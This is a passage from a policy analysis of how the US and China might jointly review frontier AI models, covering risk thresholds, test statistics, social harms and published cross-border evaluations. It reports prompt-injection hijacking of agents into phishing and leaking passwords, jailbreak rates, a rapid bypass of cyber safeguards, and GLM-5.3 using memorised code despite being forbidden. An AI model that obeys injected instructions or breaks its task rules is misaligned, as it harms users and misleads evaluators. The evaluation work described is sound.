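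MacCarthy and Schonander leave military use off their short list. They say the unsuccessful 2024 Geneva meeting focused on it, though they blame the failure mainly on the choice of delegates. Zhao thinks the dialogue could later cover nuclear command systems and other high-risk military settings, but he stresses that these are experts' ideas and that neither government has agreed to them.

The case for leaving military use out of a model review is stronger than the case for including it. Testers could measure how often a model misreads an ambiguous warning in a simulated crisis, and that might be worth doing with commercial models. But the tests would not show whether an officer would overrule the model, and neither army is likely to hand over the systems it uses. A review also would not fill the gaps in the Shenzhen understanding. TechRadar noted that the governments still have to settle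 which operations count as major.

### Three meanings of "unacceptable"

Before the September talks, a post from China's state broadcaster, CCTV, called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress took up the distinction and urged both governments to define a genuine security threat, narrowly at first. The definition could take three forms, which lead to different verdicts on the same model.

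Reviewers could set a capability limit and reject any model that can do a certain thing, whatever protections surround it. This is the easiest rule to test, and it also works for open-weight models. But it is blunt, because a model's ability to find security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers.

Reviewers could instead fail a model only if it has a dangerous capability and lacks adequate safeguards. The big American developers mostly work this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, paired each capability level with required protections, and that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

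It would be difficult to decide whether a model's safeguards are "adequate". Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the disguised requests in OpenAI's tests of harmful cyber use, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring to catch some of the rest. The company doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. A judgement that safeguards are adequate can also go out of date quickly. AISI needed only six hours to find a general way past GPT-5.5's cyber protections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

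The remaining option is a limit on the estimated probability of harm. This is closest to what people care about, but tests provide only some of the numbers needed to estimate it. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, one in ten gets past the safeguards, and one in a hundred of those succeeds only because of the model's help. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is then about 2 per cent. With five groups instead of 20, it is about 0.5 per cent. Under a limit of 1 per cent, the model fails on the first assumption and passes on the second. Testers can measure how often people get past the safeguards, but intelligence agencies would have to estimate the number of groups, and the two countries' agencies are unlikely to share their estimates.

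Companies usually express this sort of judgement in words. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, as "very low", partly because it judged the model no more capable overall than the already released Fable 5 and found no new worrying properties. That is reasonable for one model, but if each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, the total risk can climb without any model failing that test.

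Astra shows how much depends on the rule:

| What would be unacceptable | Astra behind OpenAI's safeguards | The same model if OpenAI published its weights |
|---|---|---|
| A capability at the Critical level | Fails | Fails |
| That capability without adequate safeguards | Passes, in OpenAI's judgement | Fails, because users could remove the safeguards |
| An estimated chance of severe harm above an agreed limit | Depends on the estimate; OpenAI judged the risk sufficiently low but announced no figure | More likely to fail, since the same attackers would face fewer obstacles |

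How the review defines unacceptable risk would affect the two countries differently. A limit on capability would first restrict the strongest models, which are mostly American. A rule about safeguards would be hardest on open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese models. Each government could therefore propose a defensible definition that put more of the burden on the other's companies. Combining a limit on capability with extra conditions for open release would spread the burden more evenly, though both governments could object to parts of it.

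Another difficulty is that a review just before release would come too late for a model that is dangerous during training or testing. The Hugging Face break-in took place during testing, before any release decision, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that such events made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

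The governments also could not adopt a company's thresholds and leave them unchanged, because companies keep revising their own. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because models were reaching the levels it had imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's list of versions shows a major rewrite on 24 February 2026 and updates on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Thresholds fixed in a treaty would have the opposite problem, because they could become outdated as models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year, and the next two models improved faster than that.

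### When ten attempts are not enough

If the two governments agreed on a capability limit that a model must not complete "The Last Ones" in half or more of its attempts, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview would pass with 3 out of 10 and the newer one would fail with 6 out of 10. But ten attempts are a small sample, and the same model could score differently in another ten.

A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p is the observed share of successes, n the number of runs, and z = 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

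(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it is 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83 per cent. Both intervals include the 50 per cent limit, so neither result shows whether the model exceeds it.

The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer must show that its model is below the limit, both checkpoints fail, because both ranges extend above 50 per cent. If the reviewers must show that the model is above the limit, both pass. So an American and a Chinese official could accept the same test, data and limit and still disagree about whether to release the model.

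More runs would settle whether the model's success rate is above or below 50 per cent. The Wilson interval excludes 50 per cent when the observed rate differs from it by more than 0.98 ÷ √n, where n is the number of runs. If the observed rate stays at 30 per cent, the difference is 0.2, so about 25 runs are enough. With 9 successes in 30 runs, the interval is 17 to 48 per cent. If the observed rate is 60 per cent, the difference is only 0.1, so about 100 runs are needed. The observed rate can still fall closer to 50 per cent by chance, so a careful reviewer would plan for roughly twice as many runs.

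| Underlying success rate | Runs needed if the observed rate matches it | Runs for about a four-in-five chance of a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | About 25 | About 50 |
| 60 per cent | About 100 | About 200 |
| 55 per cent | About 400 | About 800 |

The reviewers could afford many runs. A full run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 200 runs at that price would cost $17,000. The reviewers could also save runs by stopping when the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test once its estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of planned runs. Both governments would have to fix the stopping rule in advance, since otherwise either could stop when it liked the score.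 No number of runs on one range would show how the model does on a different network, and AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

A limit of 50 per cent may also be far too high. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97 per cent of the time. That would be enough for an attacker who can retry after each failure, although in practice defenders might notice the early attempts.

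Any sensible limit on a model's success rate in biological weapons tests would be close to zero, so small samples are nearly useless. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 28 per cent. It would have to fail about 380 times in a row before that upper bound fell below 1 per cent. With AISI's stopping tool, testers collect extra data when the estimated success rate is under 1 per cent, because a single rare success may be what they are looking for.

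## Could economic and social risks be reviewed in the same way?

A few of these risks could be. Before release, testers can check whether a chatbot will role-play as a 13-year-old user's girlfriend, or whether an image generator labels its pictures, but not how many people an employer will dismiss after buying the model. For harms to public order, American and Chinese officials would disagree about the right answers to the test questions.

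### Who wants them on the agenda

Most calls to address economic and social risks come from Chinese scholars, who usually ask for talks rather than tests. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, wants the two governments to discuss structural unemployment, relations between labour and capital, and education. Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao Qian, told AFP in May that the new talks might be broader than those of 2024 and could cover youth employment (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

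Xiao Qian puts jobs, education and the protection of children under "systemic risks", meaning harms to society as a whole. She thinks these may be the least politically sensitive subject, and so the easiest for the governments to show goodwill on. She also wants the two countries to act jointly on deepfakes, disinformation and AI-enabled fraud, and to make their watermarks for AI-made content compatible. Cai Cuihong would also include deepfake detection and fraud, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

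In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Junyong, the law professor who proposed joint red-teaming in Beijing Review, also calls for joint approaches to content labelling, deepfake regulation and the protection of minors. He writes that lawmakers in both countries worry about discriminatory automated decisions.

Chinese policymakers took up emotional dependence on chatbots partly because of an American case. Chinese policy discussions often cite Character.ai, a companion-chatbot service that a mother blamed for her teenage son's suicide. TC260 then listed addiction to human-like AI in the 2025 edition of its framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

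No writer seems to have asked for a joint review of market concentration, though ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes concerns that a few American companies control the best models. Public order comes up indirectly. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential Beijing think tank, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause financial, informational and social crises as well as nuclear and biological ones.

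American proposals cover these subjects less, although Knight and Singer mentioned deepfakes. AFP's preview of the autumn talks, published in The Straits Times, did not list jobs or children among the shared concerns.

| Risk | Could testers measure it on a model before release? | Would the two governments mean the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | No, only which work tasks the model can do | Roughly, though they might want different remedies |
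| Market concentration | No, it depends on prices, chips and access | Probably not, since Chinese access to American models would come up at once |
| Deepfakes | Partly: whether the model imitates real people and labels its output | Mostly, until the subject is a politician |
| Fraud | Partly: whether it refuses open requests for help, but a scam letter can look like an ordinary one | Mostly |
| Harm to minors | Partly: how it answers a child, but not whether the app checks ages | Mostly, for self-harm and sexual content |
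| Emotional dependence | Only behaviour that encourages it | Unclear |
| Bias | Partly: testers can change a name or sex in a question and compare the answers | Only in part |
| Threats to public order | Only by judging political content | No |

Fraud may not need a model review, because police can pursue fraudsters whichever model they used. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries' cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

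A joint review could also make concentration worse. Each extra test takes money and staff, and small developers have the least of both. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, it kept a dangerous tool from criminals but also let fewer people use the best one. One ChinaFile contributor expects companies to release more models this way. Reviewers worried about cyberattacks would often recommend restrictions that reviewers worried about concentration would oppose.

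### Why a model can't fail a test for job loss

Suppose two call centres, each with 100 staff, buy the same model, and it handles 30 per cent of their enquiries. One dismisses 30 people, while the other keeps everyone and answers its customers faster. Any test before release would give the model the same score in both cases, because the difference comes from the employers' decisions.

Labour economists can measure such effects after the fact, but usually for AI as a whole. They estimate how much of each occupation's work AI can do, then compare employment in the most exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones. If hiring falls for young programmers but not for young nurses, that is some evidence that AI is responsible, provided economists can rule out other causes, such as higher interest rates or a correction after years of over-hiring.

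That method usually can't show how much of the effect each model caused. Employers use several models at once, switch between them and get new versions every few months, and payroll records don't show which model did whose work. To isolate one model's effect, economists would need to compare otherwise similar employers with and without access to it. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June didn't provide that comparison, because everyone lost access at the same time, other companies' models were still available, and the service was back within three weeks, before employers had much time to change their staffing.

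Chinese tribunals have dealt with the question of responsibility more directly. In Hangzhou, a company argued that after a system upgrade AI could do much of the work of a man who supervised quality control for a language model. It offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. A court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case in Beijing, an employer argued that replacing a worker with AI was a "major change in objective circumstances". The arbitration commission ruled instead that adopting AI had been the employer's own business decision. On that reasoning, it makes little sense for a review to fail a developer's model because an employer used it to replace a worker.

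Chinese legal scholars who want employment-impact assessments would also apply them to companies that use AI. ChinaFile describes a proposal that would require companies whose systems may significantly affect jobs to report on the likely effects, consult unions, plan the transition and pay for retraining. Some economists would also tie tax breaks for AI investment to protecting jobs. The two governments could usefully compare such policies without access to a model.

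Testers could give some early warning of effects on jobs. If a new model can do 60 per cent of a set of bookkeeping tasks and the previous one could do 30 per cent, labour ministries might want to know before it is released. But there is no sensible threshold for such a score. When a model does well on a hacking test, reviewers can hope that it will refuse to hack or that its safeguards will hold. With bookkeeping, the ability that creates the risk is also what customers are paying for, so a limit on it would penalise a model for being useful.

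### Children, companions and labels

China already requires a safety assessment for one kind of social risk. Its rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI that imitates a personality to give continuing emotional support, such as companion apps and virtual partners. Providers must assess the service before launch and submit a report to the provincial branch of the CAC, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. App stores must check that the provider has done so.

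Testers could easily check several of the duties. Providers may not offer a virtual partner or family member to a minor, so testers could pose as children and ask for one. Providers must let a user leave without obstruction, so testers could say goodbye a few hundred times and count how often the chatbot urges them to stay. They could also act out a suicidal crisis, in which the service must encourage the user to seek help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The ban on "excessively catering to users" is vaguer, but testers could measure how often a model endorses plans that would clearly harm the user.

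Other duties apply to the app rather than the model. A model can't verify a user's age, and the provider builds parental controls and the reminder after every two hours of continuous use into the app. Testing only the model would therefore miss much of what protects children, but testing the finished app would show little about how the same model behaves in another company's product.

Dependence itself develops over weeks or months, so no test before launch can observe it. The Chinese rules reflect this by requiring a provider to assess its service again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how old users are and how long they use the service, and a new product has no such data. Under China's wider rules for generative AI, duties to protect users and label content also continue after launch, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express'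 *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

A review limited to frontier models might also test the wrong products. A companion app doesn't need a model capable of hacking a bank, and the Chinese rules exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering services, which are common uses of the strongest models. Both governments would have to agree to test a different set of products for this risk.

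Labels are easier to test because they only show that a machine made an image, so reviewers don't have to agree on whether it is true or offensive. China already requires providers to label AI-generated content, according to Latham & Watkins. Testers could generate 1,000 images, check that each one is labelled, then crop, compress or photograph them and check again. To see whether the two countries' systems work together, as Xiao Qian proposes, an American laboratory could run its detector on images from Chinese models, and a Chinese laboratory could do the reverse.

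A good laboratory result can be misleading. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of marked images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of the pictures on a website are AI-made and marked, then out of 10,000 pictures the detector would catch 190 of the 200 marked ones and wrongly flag 98 of the other 9,800, so about a third of its alarms would be false. The test is also of little use for open-weight models, because someone running the model on their own computer can often leave out the step that adds the mark.

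The governments would have to agree on what information a mark records. China's rules on synthetic media combine content labelling with verification of users' real identities, according to Latham & Watkins. American officials might accept a mark that identifies the model but refuse one that identifies the user, since that could help a government find the author of a cartoon it dislikes. A joint standard could avoid this problem if the mark identified only the company and the model.

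### Political content

Any test of "social risk" has to specify which answers are acceptable, and on political subjects the two governments would disagree about them. In China's filing test, a model has to refuse questions that invite content the state forbids, such as incitement to separatism. An order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology that agencies should avoid. The order applies only to what the government buys, so companies can still release other models to the public.

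The two policies conflict even over bias. China's test standard also covers discrimination, and an American official might regard a model trained hard to avoid it as ideological.

Suppose the two governments agreed on a 200-question test for harmful misinformation with a pass mark of 95 per cent, which allows 10 mistakes. Thirty of the questions are about Taiwan, Xinjiang and the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, and the other 170 might be about fake cures and investment scams. On the first 30, China's answer key requires a refusal or the official position, while the American key requires an open account of the facts and competing views. A model that answers the 30 openly and everything else correctly scores 100 per cent under the American key and 85 per cent under the Chinese one. No model can pass under both keys, because each of the 30 answers is wrong under at least one of them,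 and the two keys together allow only 20 mistakes.

If release depended on passing (level 5 on the scale), an American company would have to change what it tells Americans about Taiwan or keep its model off the market. The United States government would then be enforcing Chinese censorship. Beijing, in turn, would face an American demand that Chinese chatbots discuss 1989, and would probably call that interference in its domestic affairs.

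Publishing the scores without any legal consequence would reduce the damage but not remove it. A Chinese regulator could cite a poor score for "public order" as a reason to ban an American model, while an American politician could accuse officials of helping the Communist Party grade speech. A company that scored badly on child safety would have an incentive to call the whole test censorship, and it could cite Article 8 of the Chinese companion rules as evidence. That article bans manipulation that makes users dependent and content that encourages suicide, but it also bans content that incites subversion of state power or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

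Those rules do more than censor. A ChinaFile contributor writes that China's control of online information serves political repression and also deals with real social ills. But the same officials and procedures, and sometimes the same article of a regulation, serve both purposes. If China could adapt its content review to safety as easily as MacCarthy thinks, officials could just as easily adapt a new safety review to control content.

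### Does shared wording help?

In 2025, researchers compared American and Chinese policy documents on AI to see where the two countries perceive similar risks and favour similar ways of governing them. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems. Both countries also wanted many groups to take part in governance and saw a role for AI in improving safety.

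This is reasonable evidence that officials could agree on an agenda, but much weaker evidence that they could agree on a test, because two governments can both write "reliability" and still disagree about how many errors a medical chatbot may make. Comparing documents also can't show how officials enforce them, and in China the difference between the written rules and the CAC's practice can matter a great deal. The comparison predates China's companion rules and the alarm over Mythos in 2026, so priorities may have shifted since.

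### Include them or leave them out?

The best argument for including these risks is their scale. One ChinaFile contributor pictures AI risk as a pyramid, with biological weapons and autonomous agents at the tip and jobs, inequality, mental health and human relationships at the base. The contributor argues that the base may prove the most important part, yet governments have experimented with it much less. China's companion rules and labour rulings are among the exceptions, so Chinese officials would have practical experience to share. That might make an exchange feel less one-sided to them, particularly as Cai insists on reciprocity and objects to frameworks that the United States has defined alone.

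But several of the same scholars want a short agenda. Cai would confine cooperation to high-risk issues and warns against using "AI security" to justify restrictions on ordinary civilian AI. Xiao Qian, who in September called systemic risks potentially the easiest subject, said in May that a sweeping framework was unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow areas where the risks are clearly shared. These positions are compatible if the two countries only discuss children and jobs, but not if they set conditions on these subjects that a model must meet.

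In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, the American policy analyst Daniel Castro (2025) argues that the two countries will keep different policies but can still work together on how models behave, how to stress-test them and how to analyse incidents. By that reasoning, they could test whether chatbots press lonely users to keep talking, because both could learn from the result without adopting the same law. A test of whether a model harms "social stability" would be unsuitable, because scoring it would require choosing a political standard first.

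Leaving most of these risks out of the review would also save time. Testing for cyberattack and biological weapons risks already requires scarce specialists, and a dispute over one question about Taiwan could delay their work. Sun has suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, and the same reasoning applies to political content. Labour officials could discuss jobs, and testers could compare methods for labels and companion apps (level 1) or run the same tests in their own countries (level 3), without affecting whether a model may be released.

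The governments would still need to word the exclusion of political content carefully. A fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime is both a fraud and a political statement, and each government would be tempted to classify it in whichever way suited it. Testers could check whether the video carries a label, while each country's law would determine whether anyone may make it.

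## What have tests across borders found so far?

American and Chinese officials don't appear to have tested a model together, but testers in each country have examined the other's models on their own. CAISI, the American testing centre, has published the most of these tests. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, which it can usually download. Governments that trust each other have tested models jointly.

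### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had made Chinese AI popular abroad. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

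Testers also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

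The Commerce Department presented these results as an American victory. Lutnick said in the announcement that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and a congressman cited the evaluation in support of banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Such statements give Chinese officials reason to distrust the department's evaluations. Still, the weights are public, so a Chinese laboratory could rerun the public benchmarks and publish any discrepancy, though it couldn't rerun the private benchmarks that CAISI built.

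CAISI has since published evaluations of at least five more Chinese models.

| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models on almost every test, and much easier to hijack or jailbreak |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
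| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| 23 July 2026, with Britain's AISI | Kimi K3 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well behind the best American models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model to date |

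To estimate a lag in months, CAISI's May evaluation gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. It takes the chance that the model solves the task to be σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

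DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which largely answers the charge that it picked tests that favoured American models. But it gave five subjects equal weight, and a Chinese team could reasonably weight them differently and find a shorter lag. A review of cyberattack risk would need the hacking scores rather than an average that includes mathematics.

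### Refusals and political content

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model did much better on security than DeepSeek's had ten months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. An automated system then devised new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness CAISI found in 2025 therefore seems to belong to particular models rather than to Chinese models in general.

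Tests of whether GLM-5.2 refuses hacking requests gave contradictory results. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks without describing them as malicious. As with the tests of Astra, a reviewer's conclusion would depend on which test they ran.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. An independent evaluation in 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was also less reliable than American models at refusing requests about biological weapons. These findings matter for people who use the models as released, but they show less about a determined attacker, who can remove an open model's refusals. CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct. To judge the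 danger, a reviewer would also need to know how much the model could help once it stopped refusing.

CAISI's comparison of safeguards has a weakness that Chinese officials could fairly raise. CAISI tested the American models with the companies' filters on, as the public gets them, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, as a private host would. Both choices are realistic, but many people use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, which may have other protections. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

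The political tests would be hardest to use in a joint review. CAISI asked models about politically sensitive subjects and measured how often they agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In 2025 the rate for DeepSeek was about 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, and the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

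A model can look censored or fairly open depending on the language of the question and on the answer key, which an American agency wrote. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political test, which makes them a better basis for talks with Beijing than the 2025 reports.

### Several teams test GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone could then download the model, and by the end of October at least four outside teams had published results.

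CAISI's test came first, on 17 September. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. The ExploitBench test uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test doesn't show that either model is better at building these attacks.

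Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so a finding that open release is dangerous suits its interests. But others reached broadly similar conclusions. Irregular, a security firm, ran the model through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test, in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Agreement between a government centre, a rival company, a private firm and a Japanese agency is stronger evidence than any one of their scores, particularly because they used several different tests.

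### Chinese tests of American models

No Chinese government body appears to have published an evaluation of an American model as detailed as CAISI's reports. The closest Chinese work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose frontier-risk reports cover both American and Chinese models. In its first report, in 2025, the laboratory found that none of the models had crossed its red lines, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed its yellow line, an early-warning threshold, for biological and chemical risks.

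Chinese testers can reach closed American models only through an online service with the company's filters on, whereas CAISI often gets a version with the filters off. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the filters block half of the tasks regardless of difficulty. CAISI would score the model at 60 and a laboratory in Shanghai would score it at about 30, even if their methods were otherwise the same. The Shanghai team also couldn't always tell whether the model had failed at a task or the filter had stopped it.

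China's state security minister has also warned about Mythos, and Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. A security warning can be correct, but American testers can't check it unless it includes the test tasks, settings and scores.

A state benchmark might eventually provide those. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that Chinese authorities have started building one to evaluate AI models. It addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If it keeps to those subjects, it will overlap little with American tests of dangerous capabilities.

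Chinese companies also publish little about the safety of their own models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and for just nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis made no comparable count for American developers, so the figure doesn't show that Chinese companies test less than American ones. But if the governments agreed to share results on their own models (level 2 on the scale), Chinese officials would have few public results to start from.

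### Joint tests between friendly governments

The United States and Britain have already done some of what a US-China review would involve. In late 2024 their institutes each ran their own tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The British tests were one direction of reciprocal testing (level 4), since officials were examining another country's unreleased model. This was possible because the developer agreed and the two governments were already partners.

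A wider group of institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, without inviting China. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has open weights, so no one had to negotiate access. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published key practices and open questions for testing, according to NIST. Chinese laboratories could follow those practices without joining.

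The joint evaluation most relevant to Beijing tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking skills. On "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running its own code on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

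Kimi K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

### Why teams get different results

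The two institutes also tested GLM-5.2 separately, and their results mostly agree. CAISI put the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older than GLM-5.2. AISI found the same on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.5, which is about seven months older.

A model's score can differ between assessments even on the same benchmark. In its report of 8 July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench. In the joint assessment two weeks later, it scored 24 per cent, and neither publication explains the change. If the later figure was about as precise as the earlier one, the difference is about two standard errors, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation.

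CAISI describes several settings that affect a score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent higher on mathematics tests when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI tested a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to offer that version to customers. CAISI also gave models a fixed computing budget for each task. Before relying on its set-up, it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores, a check that takes little work and that Chinese and American teams could both adopt.

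The effects of these settings are easier to trace when testers change them one at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of the same model. The developer hosted one with the reasoning mode and filter on, and an outside company hosted the other with both off. Because all three settings changed at once, a difference between the results can't be attributed to the host, the reasoning mode or the filter alone.

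The tester's effort affects results most in tests of security. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack but not every attack that CAISI's system developed for it. CAISI had already concluded from earlier experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, because a model that withstands known attacks can still fall to new ones. A government that tested its own models only with known attacks could therefore honestly report a perfect score for a vulnerable model.

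Scoring methods can produce even larger differences. In CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench. In Anthropic's test on the same benchmark, the model succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or 14 per cent. CAISI gives credit for each of 16 milestones on the way to a full attack, while Anthropic's figure counts only complete attacks. Officials who didn't know this could think the two scores came from different models.

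In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it to. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. A team that counted only correct answers would overestimate the model's ability to find new flaws and would not notice that it had broken the rules.

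### What open weights make possible

Each government can test the other country's open-weight models without permission, and the work can be quick. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. The two governments could therefore try the same tests in parallel (level 3) now, using a Chinese open model and an American one such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. If their scores differed, they could look for the cause without sharing anything secret.

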